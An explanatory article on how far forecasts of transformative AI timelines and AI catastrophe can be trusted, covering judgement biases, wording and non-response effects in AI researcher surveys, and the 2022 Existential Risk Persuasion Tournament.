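# How reliable are probability estimates for transformative AI outcomes?

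## What these estimates are and how judgement distorts them

Researchers, forecasters and AI company staff estimate when artificial intelligence will match or exceed people across most kinds of work, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Their estimates vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports that a large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, while some leaders of AI laboratories expect human-level AI within one to four years. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

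"Transformative AI" is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An "AI catastrophe" is, unless a study defines it otherwise, an event in which AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. People disagree about what counts as comparable, so two p(doom) figures may not measure the same thing. All these estimates come from some form of elicitation, the procedure for obtaining probabilities from people, which includes the wording of the question, the incentives and the way of combining the answers.

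### Probability without repetition

An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at one in five hundred can base that figure on thousands of similar houses. Forecasters of transformative AI have no similar cases to count, because it will arrive once or never. Their estimates still have a meaning in decision theory, where the bets a person would accept on an event define their subjective probability for it, as the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) summarise in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. The number describes a state of belief, so people who know different things can hold different numbers without any of them being mistaken, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) stress in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

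Probability theory requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other. For example, a catastrophe before 2050 cannot be less likely than one before 2040. This requirement is weak, and estimates of 0.1% and 10% can both satisfy it. A gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely after every run of heads can also hold a consistent set of probabilities, even if they contradict the gambler's own belief that past tosses don't affect the next one. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that sound judgements must also be compatible with everything else a person believes, and they concede that there is no simple procedure for testing this. The betting definition is also hard to apply to human extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect on the bet.

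### Calibration, scoring and a safe decade

Forecasters are usually judged on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Checking this requires many forecasts and a record of their outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people do not naturally group events by the probability they gave them, so they seldom find out how well calibrated they are.

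Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody when to carry an umbrella. Forecasting researchers therefore also use scoring rules, which grade each forecast against the outcome. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is the standard example. For one forecast it is

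(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. To see why the rule is proper, take a forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p. The score this forecaster should expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes when p equals q. Shading the number in either direction costs points.

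Suppose forecaster A gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance within a decade and forecaster B gives it 0.1%. If the decade passes safely, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.000001, so B wins by about a hundredth of a point. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A had given a safe decade a probability of 0.90 and B had given it 0.999, so the outcome favours B by a ratio of about 1.11 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to have the right number should now be about 53% confident that B has it. If both kept the same estimates each decade, it would take 29 safe decades for the evidence to reach 20 to 1. A catastrophe would immediately favour A by 100 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

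So survival barely helps us choose between A and B, although their numbers imply very different policies. Forecasters of elections and wars avoid this problem because they can be tested on many questions. If A says 10% and B says 0.1% on each of 29 unrelated questions in one year, and none of the events happens, that year provides the same 20 to 1 evidence. Whether a good record on such questions is a reason to trust someone's AI forecasts is a crux (a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main matter). Sarma and colleagues caution that people who are well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

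### How intuition arrives at a number

With so little feedback, an estimate rests largely on judgement. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer hard questions about probability with heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work well but also produce systematic errors. These errors do not stem from wishful thinking, and several persisted when the experimenters paid for correct answers. The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) applied this research to dangers that could end civilisation, including AI, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*.

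Anchoring, the tendency to estimate too close to a number one has just seen, is the simplest distortion to demonstrate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are shown and stop adjusting too soon.

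The form of a question can shift estimates, as the wheel did. In another of their experiments, one group gave a value for each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing it so that they thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a given side of it. A second group was given the first group's median values and asked for the odds. The two tasks are formally equivalent, yet the second group's median answer was 3 to 1. The first group was too extreme, since events they had put at 10% occurred 24% of the time. The second was too cautious, since events they put at 34% on average occurred 26% of the time. Calibration therefore depends partly on how the question is asked, not only on who answers it. This matters for surveys of AI researchers, where changes in wording also change the answers.

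People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call availability. Yudkowsky recounts a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which subjects thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up by other researchers found that such errors correlated with selective reporting of deaths in newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89. Availability could bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. Estimates may be too low because no one remembers a human extinction, and people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood in memory as the worst possible. But almost everyone can recall a film in which machines turn on their makers, which could push estimates up. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as though they were a historical precedent.

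A detailed story can seem more probable than a simpler one, even though adding details cannot raise its probability. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second. Professionals at a forecasting congress in Istanbul made the equivalent error in 1982. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break at 0.47%. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to believe. Training helps somewhat, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics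 courses still committed the fallacy in one version of the Linda problem.

A step-by-step account of how an AI system seizes power may gain credibility in this way, and so, as Yudkowsky points out, may a step-by-step account of why regulators, engineers and competitors will prevent it. In a related error, people overrate outcomes that require every one of several steps to happen and underrate outcomes that can come about by any of several routes. Drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red has a probability of 48%, and drawing at least one red in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red has a probability of 52%. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most subjects preferred the first bet to a 50% bet and the 50% bet to the second, the reverse of what the probabilities favour. Whether this error inflates or deflates an estimate of AI catastrophe depends on whether a catastrophe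 would require every step in a chain or could come about by any of several routes, which is disputed.

People can judge risks and benefits by feeling instead of analysis. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" for the quick, automatic sense that something is good or bad. A person who relies on the affect heuristic judges both the risk and the benefit of a technology from that one feeling, so whatever seems good also seems safe. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this on 54 Australian students who rated 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Some had about five seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they liked. The correlation between an item's rated risk and rated benefit averaged −0.12 across items without a time limit and −0.37 under time pressure,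 which leaves less time for analysis. The groups were small, and when the researchers computed the correlation for each person, the gap was narrower (−0.33 against −0.45) and only bordered on statistical significance.

Their second experiment gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, such as the benefits of nuclear power, and tested whether their judgement of the other changed. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 1,552 people and largely confirmed the result, except that stressing low benefits did not raise perceived risk. The paper also notes that the design does not show that feeling causes the pattern, since people might instead be reasoning to an overall judgement. Either way, someone who has just heard that AI will cure diseases may rate it as safer without having learned anything about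 its safety. Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. When he expected the largest benefits of all from AI, it gave him "not the least anxiety", and only detailed work on the problem reversed this.

People are also overconfident in their estimates. Researchers ask people for a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown quantity, so the true value should fall outside it about 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside about 30% of the time, and proper scoring rules did not eliminate this overconfidence. In a study by Alpert and Raiffa that Yudkowsky cites, the figure was 42.6%. Feedback and a long explanation of calibration reduced another group's figure from 34% to 19%. Experts do no better, on Yudkowsky's evidence. Seven internationally known engineers each gave a range that they thought had an even chance of containing the height at which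 an embankment would fail, and none of the ranges contained it.

Overconfidence is a reason to distrust narrow ranges of dates in AI timelines. It is also a reason to distrust estimates of catastrophe near either 0% or 100%, since 0.1% and 99.9% each imply being wrong only one time in a thousand. Yudkowsky suggests reading an expert's "million to one" as something more like 20 to 1 when no actuarial data or well-confirmed model supports it, though he adds that this is not an exact conversion. A lottery operator does have a well-confirmed model, and so can justify very small probabilities.

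Scope insensitivity concerns the size of a harm more than its probability. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and others explain this by saying that people in all three groups pictured the same thing, a single exhausted bird. The bias affects p(doom) estimates indirectly, because a respondent who feels much the same about the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone may give them similar probabilities, even though extinction must be less likely.

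### Motivated reasoning and the warning against using all this

The errors so far arise even when people have no stake in the answer. People who do have a stake are prone to another, which Yudkowsky describes using a distinction from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich: they ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like. Even without a stake, people look for confirmation. In a task devised by Peter Wason, subjects were told that the triplet 2-4-6 fitted a rule and had to discover the rule by proposing other triplets. They mostly proposed ones that fitted their first guess, and only 21% found the rule, which was that the numbers ascend.

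Emotion makes these distortions worse. Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with, and an apparently balanced set of arguments drove the two sides further apart. Students who knew more about politics were more prone to these biases because they could think of more counterarguments.

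Yudkowsky warns, based on that last result, that people can use a list of biases to dismiss views they already reject. A reader who learns about overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy, but looks for them only in opponents, becomes slower to change their mind. Yudkowsky calls awareness of human fallibility "dangerous knowledge" and says that he avoids discussing calibration research with anyone until he has explained confirmation bias. Biases are easy to use selectively in the debate about AI, where both sides can cite real experiments. A sceptic can blame a high estimate on science fiction and vivid scenarios, and a worried researcher can blame a low one on the fact that nobody remembers an extinction.

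Showing that an estimate is biased does not refute it. Suppose that a man's fear of AI comes entirely from films. His 10% estimate is then poor evidence about AI, and others should give it little weight, but the true risk might still be 10% or more. Discovering the bias gives no reason to believe a lower number unless its direction and size are known, in which case one could subtract it, as one corrects a clock that runs five minutes fast. The laboratory results do not establish the direction and size of the bias in a particular person's AI estimate. They show, for example, that anchors pull estimates towards them, but not which anchors a given person has met or how strong the pull was.

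Many AI estimates contain few facts that anyone could check. A reader given only a figure of 10% has to rely mostly on trust in the person who gave it, so that person's habits of judgement are relevant evidence. Yudkowsky's own rule is to demolish an opponent's factual errors first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" This is sound advice on manners in argument, but it goes too far as a rule for weighing these estimates.

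The chapter has a slant of its own, since nearly every error Yudkowsky lists when he asks why so few people act on existential risks explains why they worry too little. He is franker about his own record. He had once put a 90% chance on artificial intelligence being developed between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, but by 2008 he regarded this as "complete gibberish" because the problem did not permit such a narrow distribution. Whether the forecast came true now depends on what one counts as artificial intelligence. He also acknowledges that in 2008 there was no experimental literature specifically on the psychology of existential risks. He instead applies results about birds, bank tellers and embankments, which is reasonable but remains an inference.

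### Why AI outcomes are a hard case

Forecasters' standard remedy for several of these errors is to distinguish the inside view, an estimate from the details of the case, from the outside view, an estimate from how often similar things have happened. People favour the inside view by default. Tversky and Kahneman told subjects that a group of 100 professionals contained either 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse, then showed them short descriptions of individuals. Subjects gave practically the same probabilities that a person was an engineer in both conditions. Without a description they correctly answered 70% or 30%, but even a description with no relevant information led them to answer 50%. People make a similar mistake when planning. Students in a study by Buehler and colleagues took 55 days on average to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer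 than their own worst-case forecast. They could have taken an outside view by asking how long earlier students had needed.

For AI, the remedy also requires judgement, because there is no agreed set of similar cases. No new technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity, so comparing AI with new technologies in general gives a very low estimate. The estimate is much higher if AI's arrival is compared with that of a more capable species among less capable ones. Prior intuition therefore affects the estimate through the choice of comparison, and the figure can look more objective than it is.

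Weather forecasters also get feedback that AI forecasters lack. Some predictions about AI can now be checked, but they concern nearer and narrower matters than catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues, in a paper drafted largely by language models under human direction, describe a resulting mismatch of skills. AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in tournaments, mostly about short-run geopolitics, but lack expertise in AI. No evidence yet settles how much weight each group should get.

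Estimates also vary with how the outcome is defined. In the survey that produced the median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, the median for full automation of labour, which was asked about in terms of occupations, was 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably fill every occupation too, yet the two medians are 69 years apart. People who argue about when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will arrive may mean either outcome.

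Finally, the forecast itself can affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a target, which helped make it come true. A forecast that AI will arrive soon can likewise attract money and talent that bring it sooner. Forecasts of disaster may instead make disaster less likely. If a government takes precautions because of A's 10% forecast, and they work, the decade passes safely and A scores worse than B. A careful forecaster would have to say whether the 10% already allows for people's response to it, and most published figures come without that information.

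## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

The median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task comes from a survey of AI researchers. Such surveys draw on people who know the technology, and they can also test whether a question's wording changes the answers. The organisers give two versions of the same question to randomly chosen groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is called a wording effect. AI researchers have taken part in several such experiments since 2016, and some of the effects are large.

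### The surveys from 2012 to 2023

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom reported on a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Of 549 people, 170 replied (31%). The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents' median estimate for the year by which it would have a 50% chance of existing was 2040. They also divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, giving an average of 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

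These results depend heavily on who replied. The largest group, 72 of the 170 respondents, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom hosted in Oxford. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The conference group gave the earliest median date, 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups. It also put the probability of existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors. Weighting the four groups equally would have lowered the average from 18% to 14%.

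AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 researchers, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 replies in 2022, a response rate of 17%, and 2,778 in 2023, a rate of 15%, when AI Impacts paid each respondent $50. AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, so the resulting dates are not directly comparable with 2040.

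| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" one, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

### Naming a year or naming a probability

For each milestone in the AI Impacts surveys, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone had happened. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For the question about when AI could do every task, the longest period was 40 years, a mistake in an earlier survey that the organisers kept so that the results stayed comparable.) Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so someone who names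 20 years for a 50% chance should answer 50% when asked about 20 years.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. In 2023, the average curve for AI doing every task reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who had named years, and after 34 years (2057) among people who had named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight, so neither version of the question produced it. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the date by 10 to 15 years within a single definition, a little less than the 17-year gap here.

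The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced later dates when respondents named probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect in an experiment with 24 quantities, but their result does not explain why the dates move later in these surveys. No one knows which version of the question gives more accurate answers.

The trend between surveys is more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts used the same two versions of the question each time. In 2022, the combined forecast for when AI could do every task was 37 years. A year later, even the version that produces later dates gave 34 years, so wording cannot account for the move towards earlier dates. The 2022 sample came from two conferences and the 2023 sample from six venues, but the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two answered much like the full sample.

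### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations is far larger. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about every task and 774 answered the one about every occupation. Both groups estimated when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, and were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

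Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the questions did differ in other ways. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, the other respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date for all jobs.

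Respondents may also have misread the question. In an earlier preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. They also suggest that some respondents took full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they say the later date requires economic deployment. Since professional reviewers misread the question, a researcher hurrying through the survey, which takes about 16 minutes, could misread it too.

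The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, because the extrapolation assumes a steady pace and relies on the same people's judgement.

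### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about extinction in three ways, and each respondent saw only one version. All three covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
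| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

AI could cause extinction in several ways, including through loss of control or through someone deliberately using it to build a weapon. The general question covers both, so its answer should be at least as high as the answer to the question about control. Instead, the researchers' answers were higher for the question about control, much as the students in the Linda problem rated the more specific description as more likely.

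A probable cause is what psychologists call unpacking. A homeowner asked how likely serious damage to the house is this year may think only of fire. The estimate will tend to rise if the question lists fire, flood, a burst pipe and a falling tree, although the first question already included all of these. Similarly, some respondents would not have thought of loss of control as a route to extinction if the question had not mentioned it.

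The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points. Based on the published sample sizes and spreads, the standard error of this difference is about 1.2 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey, with much smaller groups, found a gap in the same direction (15.7% against 20.5%).

Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the groups probably had similar beliefs, and the wording is the natural explanation for the difference. Because no one answered both questions, the result does not show that any individual holds contradictory beliefs. It is also unclear which estimate respondents would have changed if they had seen both. Some might have lowered their estimate for loss of control, while others might have raised their general estimate after realizing they had overlooked a serious danger. Asking everyone both questions would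 reveal this, but many people would notice the connection and make their answers agree.

Elsewhere in the survey, about 200 respondents contradicted themselves by giving some milestone a lower chance of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the effect of mentioning control look bigger than it was. On the general question, at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave a figure in between. Respondents were choosing from a few round numbers. When the question mentioned control, the share answering 10% or more rose by four points to 51%, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

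When respondents favor round numbers, the median can also stay the same while other answers change. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Estimates of timing cluster at round numbers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median times until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation were 50, 100 and 200 years. A respondent who writes 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but not negligible", so it would be a mistake to treat that answer as clearly different from 3% or 7%.

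The question's format affected answers more than mentioning control did. Every respondent in 2023 also assumed that machines would one day be able to do every task, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received 9% on average, compared with 16.2% for a direct question about extinction. Extremely bad outcomes include extinction, so their average should be the higher of the two, unless respondents expect AI to destroy humanity before it can do every task. Listing the good and neutral outcomes probably reminded people of them, so they assigned less probability to the bad ones. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent and close to those on the five-outcome question, which is fair for the medians but not for the means.

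Question wording can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included example odds for unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may protect them from such a large shift. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. This is only mildly reassuring, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

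### Who answers, and who does not

Even a perfectly worded survey of AI researchers would reflect who chooses to become one. Someone who expects AI to achieve little has less reason to enter the field. Someone who expects it to kill everyone may refuse to work on it, or may join to make it safer. The net effect on the average is unclear, but selection probably affects the estimates in some parts of the field. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the 2023 survey's median for the next 100 years. Worry about AI presumably drew many of them into the work, but they may also understand the dangers better than other researchers do, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

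Non-response is a further problem. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, although he had given a keynote at one of the conferences they drew on. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told them, dismissing talk of imminent superintelligence as misguided. He could have ticked a box marked "never", as 28 respondents did when asked for the year with a 90% chance, but Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. The sceptics who did reply therefore had less influence than their numbers warranted.

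To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three did. Two of them, from the most-cited authors, gave 50% dates that were on average 25 years earlier than their group's median, while the third gave a date 55 years later than their own group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, though they acknowledged that the sample was very small. Three replies are too few to show anything, and the 25 people who still did not reply may well have included those most like Dreyfus.

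Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. His objection has some force, because a researcher who has never considered extinction may take the question as a sign that experts consider it a serious possibility, and so enter a figure such as 5%. But survey organisers can't learn what people think about extinction without mentioning it, and respondents were free to enter zero.

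Of the researchers who answered the general question about extinction, 47% gave it a probability of 10% or more. Among everyone invited, the share would be about 7% if all the non-respondents would have given lower probabilities, and about 92% if they would all have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the people who did not respond, because a larger sample with the same response rate would leave it just as wide.

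Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women and highly cited researchers were also less likely to reply. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with people's forecasts, which suggests that the imbalance did little to bias the results. However, the comparison doesn't cover what non-respondents believe, and it would not capture Dietterich's reason for refusing.

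The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions. They could see more once they opened the survey, and 492 of the 3,270 people who did so answered no questions. Some of them may have shared Dietterich's objection, though people abandon surveys for many reasons.

The survey may also have overrepresented enthusiasts. People who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, so if they were also more willing to take part, the average is somewhat too high. But enthusiasts cannot have been a large part of the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

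### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and published the results in 2025. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reports that only 3% put existential risk first when asked an open question about what worries them most. The team says its survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about this threat.

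An open question about researchers' greatest worry can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at least a 5% chance. These results are compatible with the other survey's answers.

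Sandle (7 November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. In the 2023 survey, about 35% preferred slower progress over the next five years, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the 2023 question asked which pace of global AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and it did not offer stopping as an option. Repeating that question with a similar sample would show how much of the difference is due to a change in opinion.

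A researcher's preference for slowing down is also weak evidence of the probability they give to catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 2% may want to slow down because they think delay would do little harm, while a colleague who puts it at 20% may oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful developer would take the lead.

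## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants estimated the chances of global disasters, wrote down their reasons and argued with each other, with money at stake. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, takes about 15 minutes, and nobody challenges the respondents' answers. About half of the XPT participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. FRI hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer together, but they still disagreed widely at the end, most of all about AI.

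### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its design in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*. In the first stage, participants made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised once more. Participants gave reasons at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

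The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant answered those about existential risk and a random selection of 45 questions about nearer events. FRI spent about six months on the definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had referred to anything from annoyance to extinction. It used the 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted any fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

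FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate short-run forecasts, as measured by a proper scoring rule. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. A bonus for accuracy gives participants little incentive on a question about 2100, since few expect to be alive to collect it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes so slowly.

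For long-run questions, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimate, which earned them nothing, and then predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. They earned more the closer those predictions were. The published medians for 2100 come from the participants' own, unpaid estimates.

Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who try to predict what careful forecasters will conclude have to think through the evidence as those forecasters would. The choice of target matters, because people asked to predict a random New Yorker's answer would do best to guess what New Yorkers say, however wrong they are. Karger and his collaborators tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions. One third earned nothing for accuracy, another third earned money under a proper scoring rule, and the rest earned money for matching superforecasters. The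 last two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. This supports using reciprocal scoring on questions where superforecasters have a good record, but they do not yet have one on questions about 2100.

### The estimates

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
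| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The size of the gap between the groups depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but only a third of a percentage point higher. For 2100, it is less than six times the superforecasters', but almost ten points higher. Karger points out that ratios matter more for a cost-benefit calculation, which multiplies the probability by the size of the loss. Percentage points matter more to a government that wants to keep the risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

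Individuals within each group differed far more than the group medians did. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for AI and nuclear war, but both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100. Forecasters can estimate natural risks by counting past events in the geological and astronomical record, but they have no such record for AI or nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Karger suggests that they may see the world as fragile in general, or may expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

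The groups also differed little in their forecasts of AI's abilities. FRI defined an advanced AI system by a long list of capabilities. The experts expected such a system by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. They disagreed more about what would follow. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

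In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so differences over timing account for only a small part of the gap.

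### Why debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts in four months of discussion. Human extinction from AI by 2100 was one of the few questions on which the groups came closer. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters' median also fell. Karger and colleagues are cautious even about this result, because the statistical test treats the forecasts as independent although the participants had been talking to each other for months, and because news about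 AI safety might have reassured the experts.

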